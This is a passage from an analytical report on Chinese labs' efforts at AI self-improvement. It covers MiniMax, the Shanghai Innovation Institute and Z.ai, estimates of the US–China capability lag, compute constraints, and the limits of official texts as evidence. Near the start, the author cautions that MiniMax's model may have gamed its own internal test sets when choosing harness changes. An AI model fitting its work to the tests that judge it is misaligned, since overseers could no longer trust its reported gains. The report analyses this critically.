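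MiniMax reports that performance rose by 30% on its internal evaluation sets, but it does not say whether M2.7 used the same sets to decide which changes to keep. If it did, part of the gain may come from fitting the harness to those tests. All the changes MiniMax lists are to the settings and software around the model, so they would have left its trained parameters unchanged. The test falls in the second stage of the five-stage scale because M2.7 carried out a procedure that people designed and chose its own changes within it. MiniMax says that M2.7 also helped to improve the learning process and harness for its reinforcement learning experiments. That is closer to the final stage, but the company gives no measurements showing whether later rounds of research became faster.

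The company also tested M2.7 on 22 machine learning competitions from MLE Bench Lite, which OpenAI made public. M2.7 had 24 hours for each of three trials, and after each round it wrote itself a note and criticised its results. Its best run won 15 medals, nine of them gold. Its average medal rate was 66.6%, compared with 75.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Other developers can repeat this test more easily than the internal one, but the comparison comes from MiniMax. The competitions are small enough to run on a single graphics chip, so success in them is weak evidence that M2.7 could do research on large models.

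MiniMax expects self-evolution to move gradually towards full autonomy, with AI handling data, training and evaluation without people. It does not mention a race with the United States or a lasting lead.

### The Shanghai Innovation Institute's 100 architectures

The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环) in September 2025. According to Qian, its software automatically records how agents use tools in real settings and feeds the records directly into model training. Unlike MiniMax's harness test, this loop changes the model itself, so later versions inherit what it learns.

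On the evidence Qian reports, the institute's software still falls short of the third stage, because it records whatever happens to the agents rather than identifying what experience it lacks and seeking it out, as a third-stage system would.

The institute also claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures, or plans for how a network's parts connect, in two days. That is about one every half hour, which suggests that the system tested them quickly on small models, even if it ran many tests at once. Computers have searched for architectures automatically for years, and the number they find matters less than whether any of them works better than existing designs when a lab trains a large model with it. Qian does not report any such comparison.

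The institute described its work in terms of "agentic capability" (能动性) and the government's targets for AI Plus. Qian found no mention of recursive self-improvement in the announcements from the institute or MiniMax, though she thinks most technical readers would say that both were attempting it. MiniMax came closer to the term in its post on M2.7, where it called a model's ability to "recursively evolve its own harness" critical.

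### Z.ai's plan to train itself

On September 13, 2026, Z.ai said that about 60% of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising round, or roughly US$3 billion, would support its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie posts: Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI") describes the whole 60% as money for recursive self-improvement. This overstates the commitment, since the 60% also covers the next GLM models, and a company has to spend heavily on its next model whether or not that model helps to build the one after.

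凤凰网 also sets out the design. Each generation of GLM would train in environments that the previous generation had built, so the plan meets the test of inheritance. It has three parts:

- **Data.** Models play against each other and review each other's work. Rules and test runs filter the results, and people check a sample.
- **Environments.** Agents collect real-world tasks and turn them into training exercises. They try each task themselves, write a program that checks the answer and confirm that a solution exists.
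- **Infrastructure.** Models help to write and improve the low-level software that trains and runs the next models.

The human spot checks in the first part are hard to reconcile with the word "fully". The second part would come close to the third stage if the agents chose the tasks they most needed to practise, but the reported plan emphasises producing more, harder and more varied tasks.

Four days after the announcement, Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, published results from the third part. He wrote that the company was "still far from" recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop already exists". In two weeks, agents had tripled the throughput of the software that serves GLM-5.3-Flash to users. Yicai puts the gain at 3.2 times and reports that an agent running on the related model GLM-5.3 did most of the work. The system runs on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips.

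Tang said that when the agents got stuck, it was rarely because they could not write code. More often, they did not know why performance had fallen. A message that throughput is down 20% does not identify the cause, and a full test takes hours. To help the agents succeed, his team built tools that give them quick, specific answers about whether a calculation was correct, where the time went and which option worked better under given conditions.

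He gave three examples. In one, rounding errors built up as texts became longer, and the fix is now part of Flash Linear Attention, an outside software project. In another, the agent traced a delay across two programming languages and cut the overhead of moving data from over 30% to under 1%. In the last, it found code that repeated the same calculation four times, and rewriting that code made it 1.71 times as fast.

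The Flash Linear Attention fix is the best evidence from outside the company, because the project accepted it and other developers can inspect the code. It confirms one repair but not the threefold gain. None of the accounts of MiniMax, the Shanghai institute or Z.ai cites an outside evaluator with access to the lab, as METR had at Anthropic. Anyone may be able to test the models that Chinese labs release, but those tests can't show how much of the development work AI did.

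Tang's figure also depends on a weak starting point. He said the software for the Chinese chips was immature, some basic components were missing, and his team often had to guess how the chips worked because the documentation was poor. Large gains are easier under those conditions, and the next threefold improvement would probably be much harder. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own speed-up tests.

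Faster software frees chips for research, though it does not make a model more intelligent. If a lab used 40% of its computing power to serve users, a threefold gain in throughput would free about 27% of its total computing power. People at Z.ai still set the goals, build the tools that give feedback and review every high-risk change. Yicai reports that Tang sees a second benefit, since each task an agent completes can become a training exercise for its successor.

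By early November Tang was describing recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang also argued it could transform research while creating new risks for human oversight. In January he had placed his hopes for the year in better memory and continual learning, so his emphasis on self-improvement seems to have grown as Z.ai's own agents began to do more of the work.

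### The slower loop through robots

Some Chinese researchers who want AI to improve itself think that it must do so by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, described this process before the company's listing in January 2026. First a lab builds a "brain" that handles language and images and can judge the physical world. Then it adds hands and feet, so that the AI can use a world model to predict what its actions will do, and then act. The results become a training signal that changes the model, completing the loop.

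Qian finds versions of this idea among company founders, academics and scientists close to the state. They do not all give the body the same role:

- **Zhang Bo** of Tsinghua, who began China's research on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects AI to pass through three kinds of interaction: language models with people, agents with the virtual world, and robots with the physical world. He thinks intelligence cannot be separated from perceiving and acting.
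- **Zhu Songchun** of BIGAI puts more weight on emotion and language. His institute wants AI to learn in human society and form its own values from human examples.
- **Andrew Yao** thinks AI needs a body to understand the physical world, but he expects large models to remain the core of everything that follows.

Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, also belongs to this group. According to Qian, he thinks an AGI must be able to deal with its physical surroundings and with people, as well as process data. At a conference that July, he argued that an AI should be able to take a broad goal, divide it into tasks, act, and use the results to keep refining its own behaviour. This is self-improvement in a loose sense. He said it three months after the lecture, so it is only weak evidence of what he told the Politburo.

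Some of the parts needed for self-improving robots already exist. Alibaba and Ant Group have released AI models for robots, and local governments have paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise real tasks, sometimes under remote human control. Tsinghua researchers have proposed a robot that would continually update its memory, goals, physical abilities and underlying model.

A self-improvement loop that depends on robots is likely to be slower than one that runs in software. A computer can test many versions of a program at once and discard the failures, but a robot that drops a plate can't try again until someone clears it up. Adding robots increases the number of attempts without making each one quicker. That could limit how fast a lead compounds, but it would also make the lead harder to copy, because a rival might need a similar number of robots working in similar places.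 China's factories could then become an advantage.

### Qian's thesis after the turn to software

Qian wrote in the spring of 2026 that Chinese thinking was converging on this embodied loop. She said that its supporters rarely treated coding as a "silver bullet" and that their loop would close far more slowly than the American one. She had good evidence about the people she cited, and the Five-Year Plan also seemed to support her, since it lists embodied AI just before its call to explore paths to AGI.

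Z.ai is now the main counterexample to Qian's thesis, even though her clearest description of the embodied loop comes from its chief executive. The plan Z.ai presented to investors needs no robots, because data, training environments and infrastructure are all software. The five-stage paper is also evidence against her thesis, because it describes software engineering as the easier path and robotics as one of the harder ones. ByteDance, which she associates with world models, contributed to the paper, as did the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director considers embodied interaction the final step toward AGI. Large institutions employ researchers with different views, so the paper does not show that their leaders have changed their minds.

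Qian's warning that labs could automate their research without using the American term has held up much better. She reasoned that coding agents are useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and MiniMax and the Shanghai institute are good examples of this. But she also thought Chinese researchers had no incentive to use American terms. Within months Z.ai had one, because it needed to raise money and investors had heard a great deal about self-improvement from Anthropic and OpenAI. Part of the change since spring may therefore be that Chinese labs are giving a fashionable name to work they were already doing.

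She also argued that China's shortage of computing power encouraged theories of AGI in which chips mattered less, such as the embodied loop. At Z.ai, however, the shortage seems to have been a reason to start the software loop early, since Tang's agents spent their two weeks getting more out of Chinese chips.

The two loops can also come one after the other. Zhang Bo puts interaction with the physical world last, and Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that he expected models to improve themselves before embodied AI arrived. A lab could therefore automate much of its research before building robots and still believe that AGI needs a body. Qian's thesis describes what many Chinese scientists think AGI will ultimately require, but it is a poor guide to what the leading companies are building first.

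The October papers on self-improving robots borrow heavily from software. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a language model improves an embodied agent's skills by rewriting code, much as M2.7 rewrote its harness. If this works on physical robots, their self-improvement loop could run faster than Qian expected.

### What sort of advantage a loop would bring

CNA reports that the researchers who devised the five stages think automating parts of AI research could help model developers compete and shorten their development cycles. This is the clearest link between self-improvement and competition in the Chinese accounts so far. It concerns companies, though, and in CNA's report the researchers do not claim that the first company to succeed would keep pulling ahead. CNA, not the researchers, makes the comparison with the United States.

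A leading company might also have trouble keeping its advantage if self-improvement depended on data from users. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of how Chinese labs keep up, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better models in-house than Z.ai and Moonshot. But American companies often take months to release a model, while Chinese labs release theirs sooner, which could strongly favour the Chinese labs if user data proved necessary. Z.ai's self-improvement loop depends partly on real-world tasks, which users could supply. Anthropic's published tests of its models' research ability mostly use experiments that it can run in-house, and a lab with more chips can run more of them.

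## Chinese estimates of the American lead and of the limits set by computing power

Leaders of Chinese labs say their American rivals have far more chips for experiments, and nearly all say China is behind. Those who give a figure put the gap at between three months and a year. The figures are hard to compare because one speaker may be thinking of test scores and another of the chance of ever taking the lead.

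### What Chinese lab leaders say

At the AGI-Next meeting in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu warned against taking too much comfort from the success of Chinese open models. According to Geopolitechs, he said that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", while ChinaTalk's translation says that it "might still be widening". He gave no figure for the gap. His reason was that American companies keep most of their models closed. Chinese labs can therefore top a ranking of open models without getting any closer to the closed ones.

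The moderator later asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said 20% and called that very optimistic. Liu quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent" in the CNN analysis *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, but the published transcripts give 20%. Since Lin thought the number generous, it is fair to treat it as an upper limit. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the chance "quite high", but named chipmaking as one of the main conditions.

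When the moderator asked whether he feared a widening compute gap, Lin answered that he was "OK not being the best in the world" if his models solved real problems. He probably does not think, then, that second place will be worth nothing.

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, estimated that Chinese models are on average about six months behind American ones. In an interview that NetEase had carried by March 2026, he said that the lag was only three months when DeepSeek released R1, and that Google's Gemini might since have widened it to 12. Part of this variation comes from timing, since the lag shrinks when a Chinese lab releases a model and grows when an American lab does.

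Lee also explained why he expects Chinese labs to keep catching up. He compared the work to landing on the moon, where the first landing is the hardest. Once someone has shown that a result is possible, others can reach it by reverse engineering, by training on the leader's outputs or by finding their own route. This argument counters the premise that rivals cannot copy a gain in time. It is strongest when the leader releases the model, because followers learn much less from a system they cannot see or use.

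In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their model knew less about the world than closed models such as Gemini 3.0 Pro, needed more words to reach answers of the same quality and did worse on complex tasks. They first estimated the lag in months the following April, when they previewed V4. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they wrote that the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They inferred from this that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

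By September 2026 the engineers' accounts had changed little. Researchers at Chinese labs told the Wall Street Journal that they still trailed American labs by months or more, according to the article in Mint. Some thought the technology was too immature to threaten humanity soon. Qian suggested to the paper that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because their models are further ahead. If she is right, the lag also affects how alarmed Chinese researchers are.

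The Journal also reports that Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, alarmed Beijing, and that officials pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had done so. According to Amodei, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. If Z.ai's claim is right, the company matched Mythos about two months after its release and about six months after Anthropic began using it.

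### Outside measures

Three estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 trailed the American frontier, made within weeks of each other, ranged from two to about eight months. DeepSeek's published scores made the model look about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek's researchers judged that it was three to six months behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the model in April 2026 and found that it was about eight months behind and performed much like GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

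Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. Both are so close to the maximum that these tests can hardly separate them. The gap was much wider on two tests whose questions are not public. On PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so these results are probably a better guide to general ability.

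CAISI belongs to a government that restricts chip sales to China, and a large American lead makes the restrictions look effective. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on one science test to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

Other outside estimates mostly fall between DeepSeek's and CAISI's. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the V4 results as broadly consistent with a lead of about seven months. In May, Epoch AI put the lag of open models at about four months, which is a slightly different comparison because not all open models are Chinese and some Chinese models are closed. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated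 a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

| Source | Date | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee | By March 2026 | 3 to 12 months, about 6 on average | Personal judgement |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | V4 on reasoning tests |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | V4 on tests in five fields |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | About 4 months | Open models |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks |
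| Chinese lab researchers | September 2026 | "Months or more" | Personal judgement |

Trump claimed in September that the lead was at least a year, which only the top of Lee's range reaches. Chinese and outside estimates overlap, so Chinese researchers do not seem to be hiding a much larger gap, at least for released models. Nobody outside the American labs can measure how far ahead the labs' unreleased models are.

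Stanford University's 2026 AI Index is the main exception. State of AI reports that the Index concludes the performance gap has effectively closed, and also notes that Chinese models have reached the top five on broad leaderboards. Yao's remarks at AGI-Next suggest one way to reconcile this with CAISI's result. He said most consumers do not need a very strong model most of the time and use chatbots as better search engines. A ranking based on everyday questions could therefore show a tie between two models that are far apart on hard engineering work.

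The estimates also go out of date quickly. In July, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk said Americans had thought they were pulling further ahead until GLM-5.2 and then Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared. His colleague Jordan Schneider still rated K3 below Mythos.

### Why a lag in months is not a gap in capability

A lag in months measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The gap in capability is that lag multiplied by the leader's rate of progress since then. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag is a gap of about 5 points. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same lag would be a gap of about 10 points.

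The two measures can even move in opposite directions. If Chinese labs cut their lag from six months to four while frontier models start improving twice as fast, the gap grows from 7.5 points to 10. To keep it at 7.5 points, the labs would have to cut their lag to three months. Such a speedup is realistic, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

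In the spring of 2026, an eight-month lead amounted to about 460 points on CAISI's scale, with V4 at about 800 and GPT-5.5 at about 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by about 12. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI finds that the American lead has tended to stay at roughly eight months. That is consistent with Tang's worry about a widening gap if American labs are speeding up, because the same eight months would then cover more progress.

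Yao said that a very good model might complete eight or nine of an employee's ten daily tasks, and a weaker one five or six. Because the employee does not know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, they have to check them all. For this reason, Yao said, many Americans will pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $50 or $20. Yao expected the difference between strong and slightly weaker models to keep growing in the business market.

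Yao was talking about sales, but his point suggests that a lead could grow even without AI doing research. The company with the best model earns more and can buy more chips to help build the next one. Low prices weaken this effect by winning over customers who don't need the best model, and DeepSeek competes largely on price.

### Training, experiments and serving users

Chinese labs need chips to train models, run experiments and serve users, and a chip used for one of these tasks cannot do the others at the same time.

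**Training.** DeepSeek's researchers attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations used in training. They planned to correct this by using more computing power in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. They also expected gains from using more in reinforcement learning, a later stage. Its computing budget already exceeded 10% of the budget for pre-training, and the model had kept improving as it grew.

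DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that compute was the one thing keeping China's top labs from catching up, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, which cites minutes of the meeting, reports that he said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model at a certain scale, apparently that of the largest American models, even if it spent all 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) of its new funding on computing power. Money is therefore a limit, along with export controls.

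Telling investors that their money will not be enough is an odd way for a founder to raise funds, though he has an obvious reason to say that he lacks only chips. His researchers had also written something similar about V3.2 five months earlier.

**Experiments.** Researchers usually test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. Lin said that in 2023 his team experimented on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it could not afford to run every test on one with 7 billion. Small models help researchers rule out bad ideas, but some ideas work at one size and fail at another, so a lab that can run more large tests makes fewer expensive mistakes.

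Lin estimated that American compute exceeded China's by "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. He added that American companies put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while delivery work took up most of his own team's compute. These two disadvantages multiply. For example, if an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese lab and uses half of them for research, while the Chinese lab uses a tenth, the American lab has 50 times as much compute for research.

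A lab can make up for weaker training by letting a model reason for longer, but this takes more computing power every time somebody asks a question. DeepSeek tested the idea with V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 that writes out much longer reasoning. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, Speciale was rated 2,701, almost equal to Gemini 3.0 Pro's 2,708. But it used about 77,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, against Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek trained the official V3.2 under a stricter token limit to hold down cost and delay. That version used 42,000 tokens and was rated only 2,386.

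Releasing open weights moves some of this burden to customers, who can run the models on their own machines. The commentator Kevin Xu, as cited by Zakaria, argued that an organisation would need about a dozen graphics chips, costing a couple of million dollars, to run Kimi K3. The lab saves its own chips but gives up income and some of the user data that might improve its next model.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, told the South China Morning Post, in the article that CNA republished, that American companies seemed to be several months ahead and had more compute for serving users. He praised Chinese researchers' skill in getting results from scarce hardware but said the constraints "do still bite".

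### Why automated research may need more chips

When people do the research, a lab's progress depends partly on how many good researchers it has, because they need time to think of experiments, write the code and read the results. If AI agents take over this work, a lab can prepare far more experiments, and the number of chips available to run them is more likely to become the limit.

Suppose two labs each have enough researchers to prepare 40 experiments of the same size every week. One has enough chips to run 200 a week and the other has enough for 50. Both run 40, so the first lab's extra chips do not give it more experiments. Then both adopt equally good agents that can prepare 200 experiments a week. The first lab now runs 200, five times as many as before, while the second can run only 50, an increase of a quarter. The first lab therefore goes from running the same number of experiments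 as the second to running four times as many. The agents also need chips, which leaves fewer for the experiments.

This is the most serious reason to think that automated research would favour the United States even if Chinese agents were just as good. Lin unintentionally strengthened the argument at AGI-Next when he said that an automated AI researcher might not need much self-learning, because training models could become a standard procedure. If that happened, every lab could have plenty of research labour, and chips would be one of the main differences between them.

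The example leaves out the quality of the experiments. A lab can learn more from 50 well-chosen experiments than from 200 poorly chosen ones, and if agents became good at choosing, they might reduce the need for chips. Some useful research is also cheap. Any large Chinese lab could afford the $18,000 of compute that Anthropic's agents used on their AI safety problem, though research on production-scale models is far more expensive.

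Tang told Z.ai employees in July that the company would spend two years working on AI systems that improve themselves, under the name "Touch High Project", according to the article in Mint. He evidently thinks the attempt is worth making despite a shortage of chips.

### Chinese replies: efficiency

Lin argued that scarcity has advantages. He said that companies with plenty of chips waste some of them on training runs that turn out to be useless. They also have little reason to design their algorithms and computing systems together, he said, while companies without enough chips must do so.

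DeepSeek V4 reduces the computing power and memory needed to process very long texts. A model stores information about everything it has read and refers back to it for each new word, which takes a great deal of both. DeepSeek compressed this information and made the model examine only some of it closely. For a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for the stored information. The reductions are greatest for long tasks, such as those that agents carry out, and smaller for short questions.

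Tang wanted the industry to measure "intelligence efficiency", or how much intelligence a company gains for each unit of resources. He said a lab that kept enlarging its training data might spend one or two billion dollars and get very little in return. If so, a country with ten times the chips would make much less than ten times the progress. DeepSeek's researchers seem to disagree, since they expected more compute to improve both V3.2's knowledge and its reasoning. Tang intended to keep scaling up while he looked for something better.

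Efficiency gains are also hard to keep from competitors, especially for labs that publish their methods. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said that a training method called Muon had doubled what his team got from each token of training data. DeepSeek then used Muon to train V4. American labs can read the same papers, and if a new method makes every chip twice as productive in both countries, the ratio of their effective computing power stays the same. Lin's argument works only if companies with plenty of chips neglect such methods, and they have more reason to adopt them as their own costs rise.

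### Chinese replies: domestic chips

According to the minutes that Yicai Global cites, Liang considered Huawei's 950 SuperPod, a large system of linked AI chips, comparable in performance and price to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. He expected Huawei's remaining software problems to be largely resolved within a year, and saw the main constraint as the number of systems Huawei could make. DeepSeek works closely with Huawei, so Liang had reason to praise its systems, though his point about production does not flatter either company.

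Yao also named chip production as a main bottleneck, especially lithography, the process of printing tiny circuits on silicon. He thought China already had strong advantages in electricity and infrastructure. Data centres need large amounts of power, so these advantages would matter a great deal if China could make enough chips, but they cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

Labs can also design models to suit weaker hardware. V4-Pro activates only about 3% of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and the parts it needs may sit on different chips, which must then exchange data. DeepSeek rearranged the work so that the chips calculate on one batch while they send the next. Above a certain speed, faster links between chips then bring little benefit, so a system with slower links can perform about as well. The change made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on general work in tests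 on Nvidia and Huawei chips. But DeepSeek published the code for Nvidia's platform, which suggests that developers outside the company still rely mostly on American hardware.

### Chinese replies: AI-written chip software

The other bottleneck Yao named was software, and AI can help with that directly. Nvidia's great advantage is CUDA, the platform most AI developers write their programs on. DeepSeek uses a programming language called TileLang to write fast routines more easily and to depend less on CUDA. Yicai Global reports that, according to the minutes, this reduces performance by only 1% to 2%.

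Z.ai's agents roughly tripled the throughput of GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips. If a lab could repeat that gain across all its work, and American labs gained nothing similar, a tenfold shortage of compute would shrink to about threefold and a hundredfold shortage to about thirtyfold. Neither condition is likely to hold in full, because the gain was in serving one model, from a weak starting point, and American labs also use agents to improve their own code.

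Better software gets more out of the chips a lab already has, and Z.ai's agents needed only two weeks to produce it. Better chips take far longer. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked Lin what sort of model he would be building in three years, because they needed that long to bring out a chip. He told them he did not know whether he would still be at the company. The models turned out to use the same basic design as before, and Lin said in January that he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

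## Why official texts are weak evidence of what leaders believe

The founders of Chinese labs answer questions from moderators and investors, and some of their private answers leak. Foreign analysts cannot ask Xi Jinping whether he expects AI to improve itself, so they infer his beliefs from speeches, readouts and plans. This requires them to assume that the leader wrote the text or had it written for him, that it expresses what he thinks, that their translation is right, and that he has no interest in subjects it leaves out. Each assumption can fail, and each has misled someone about Chinese AI policy.

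### Who wrote the text

Leading officials have staff who write for them. Zhao explains in *Ghostwriters of Reform* that people in Party and government offices call this "writing work", which ranges from banquet toasts to major speeches and signed articles. Zhao treats the speeches and articles as a kind of research that needs clear concepts and a coherent argument. This means some of the thinking in them is the drafter's. State Security Minister Chen Yixin signed the essay on six AI risks, but his staff may have chosen which risks to include.

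Even the Party's account of Xi's ideas is partly other people's work. In 2015 He Yiting, a senior figure at the school that trains top officials, was assigned to define Xi's thinking for ordinary Party members. The work took ten academics two years, according to ChinaFile's *The Communist Party Ghostwriters Who Wrote the Book on Xi Jinping*.

ChinaTalk's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* notes that even if Xi headed the drafting of his report to the 2022 congress, he had to build agreement on it, and his earlier speeches were part of that process. Jiang Zemin, an earlier leader, set out his main theory at length in July 2001, more than a year before a Party congress took it up. Leaders may therefore use speeches to test new ideas, and the ideas in a congress report may be compromises.

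Government plans have even more authors. Eight bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), among them the industry ministry (MIIT), the internet regulator, the education ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. A sentence in such a plan may be there because one body wanted it and the others did not object.

Bylines can mislead too. Some Party units publish under names that look personal but that insiders recognise as code for the unit. In July 2026, *Qiushi*'s website published an article about the Hugging Face break-in under the name Zhong Yan. An outsider cannot tell from the name alone whether Zhong Yan is one person.

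### Whether the leader believes it

A leader may approve a text that does not express his private view. Party leaders announce their decisions in fixed formulas called *tifa* (提法), according to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND. They argue over these formulas in internal channels and publish them once they have at least the appearance of agreement. Lower officials then repeat the words exactly to show loyalty. The published formula is good evidence of what the leaders agreed to say, but it does not show who disagreed or how strongly.

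When Chinese institutions repeat official statements on AI, this is mostly evidence of obedience. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a study guide for staff and students, listed the readout of the Politburo's April session on AI as one of 12 compulsory items, along with Xi's remarks at a tree planting. An analyst who measured interest in AI by counting references to it on Chinese campuses that May would have included some required study.

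Officials also choose their words for particular audiences. In early 2025 Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who heads the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would "not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In ChinaTalk's staged debate *An anon asks the question*, a sceptic takes Ding's words as evidence that China is not racing, while a believer thinks he was trying not to alarm Washington. Around the same time Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, told readers of the *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Ding and Gao may simply disagree, but officials would have reason to sound calmer abroad than at home whatever they believed.

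Lower levels of government use central slogans for their own purposes. The State Council wanted more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027. In its action plan of December 2025, Chongqing promised the same figure by 2026 and tied AI Plus to "Digital Chongqing", a programme the city was already running. The earlier date could reflect enthusiasm for AI, but it could also reflect a wish to win Beijing's approval for that programme.

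Companies have their own reasons to talk about AGI, and readers sometimes attribute their statements to the state. A Jamestown Foundation article quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, saying that AGI is certain, and treats this as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers it attainable. But Wu was speaking at a sales event for Alibaba's cloud business. The article also says that the investment firm Shanda hired a Tsinghua professor, Dai Jifeng, to build an AGI company that could compete with DeepSeek, and describes this as private capital following Party priorities. Shanda could just as easily have been responding to DeepSeek's success.

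### Whether the translation is right

Like the term for AGI, the word 安全 causes trouble. In 2018 and again in 2025, Xi called for AI to be 安全、可靠、可控. DigiChina translated this in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while contributors to its 2025 forum wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable". Anyone who compared the two English versions might conclude that Xi had moved from worrying about national security to worrying about AI safety, although he used the same Chinese words both times.

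The Chinese word 安全 can mean safety or security. The CSET translators of the State Council (2025) text of AI Plus define safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm, and they chose one word or both case by case. An escaped AI system is a safety problem and a foreign hacker is a security problem, so English readers depend on the translators' guess about which one the drafters meant.

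A translator can also add an American idea by accident. In 2025 Xi told the Politburo to 占领先机, which Jamestown renders as "seize the decisive opportunity". The phrase is about moving early, and nothing in it means "decisive". Americans who expect a lead to compound often talk about a "decisive strategic advantage", so the extra word can make Xi seem to share their view.

Leaders may use the same phrase as scientists without having borrowed it from them. Scott Singer wrote in DigiChina's forum that Xi had taken the idea of AI as a "global public good" directly from the scientists who met in Venice in 2024. This is possible, since some of those scientists have contacts in government. But the Chinese phrase, 国际公共产品 ("international public good"), is used much more widely. It also appears in a Five-Year Plan section heading, above a passage on climate change, infectious disease, terrorism and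 cross-border crime.

### What silence shows

Analysts who search official texts for Silicon Valley's terms can miss passages that discuss the same subject in other words. For example, a search for the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement would miss both of the following passages. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), an annual report from the industry ministry's research academy, describes a leap in which models undergo "autonomous iteration" (自主迭代) as they interact with the real world. A draft plan for AI in Chongqing from 2026 to 2030 has a section on speeding up the "endogenous evolution" of agents (智能体内生进化).

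These phrases do not prove that the writers expect an intelligence explosion, since "autonomous iteration" could mean only that models learn from feedback. The Chongqing planners put their section in a chapter on basic infrastructure, after computing power, data and models, which suggests they see evolving agents as one more thing for the city to supply. But Qian is right that Chinese researchers often have no reason to use American terms, so the absence of those terms is weak evidence of what the researchers believe.

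A subject may also be missing from a public text because of secrecy. In October 2025 a Bank of China research paper compared how China and the United States use AI in industry. Its cover lists three grades of circulation, from one star for public to three for internal reference, and this paper has one star. Papers with three stars may be more candid. The notice that introduces Chongqing's action plan ends with a note that the published text is abridged, but readers can't tell what was left out.

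The absence of AGI from an official text is weak evidence of what leaders believe if even leaders who take AGI seriously would probably have left it out. Suppose such leaders would omit it from a policy on factories and hospitals 80% of the time, and other leaders would do so 95% of the time. A reader who initially thinks both kinds of leader equally likely should lower the chance that these leaders take AGI seriously only from 50% to 46% if the policy doesn't mention it. A mention would raise the chance from 50% to 80%, provided the leaders themselves put it there. The percentages are invented, but a mention is much stronger evidence than silence in any text where most writers would leave AGI out anyway.

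Silence is stronger evidence when the system expects officials to speak. Wang argues that when officials don't repeat a formula that leaders have announced, it may be a sign of a dispute inside the Party. His main example is the formula "integrated approach to development and security", which Party leaders resisted before they endorsed it. By the same reasoning, it was worth noticing that a provincial academic did not use the phrase "intelligence explosion" when writing two weeks after *Qiushi* warned about one.

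### Two readings of AI Plus

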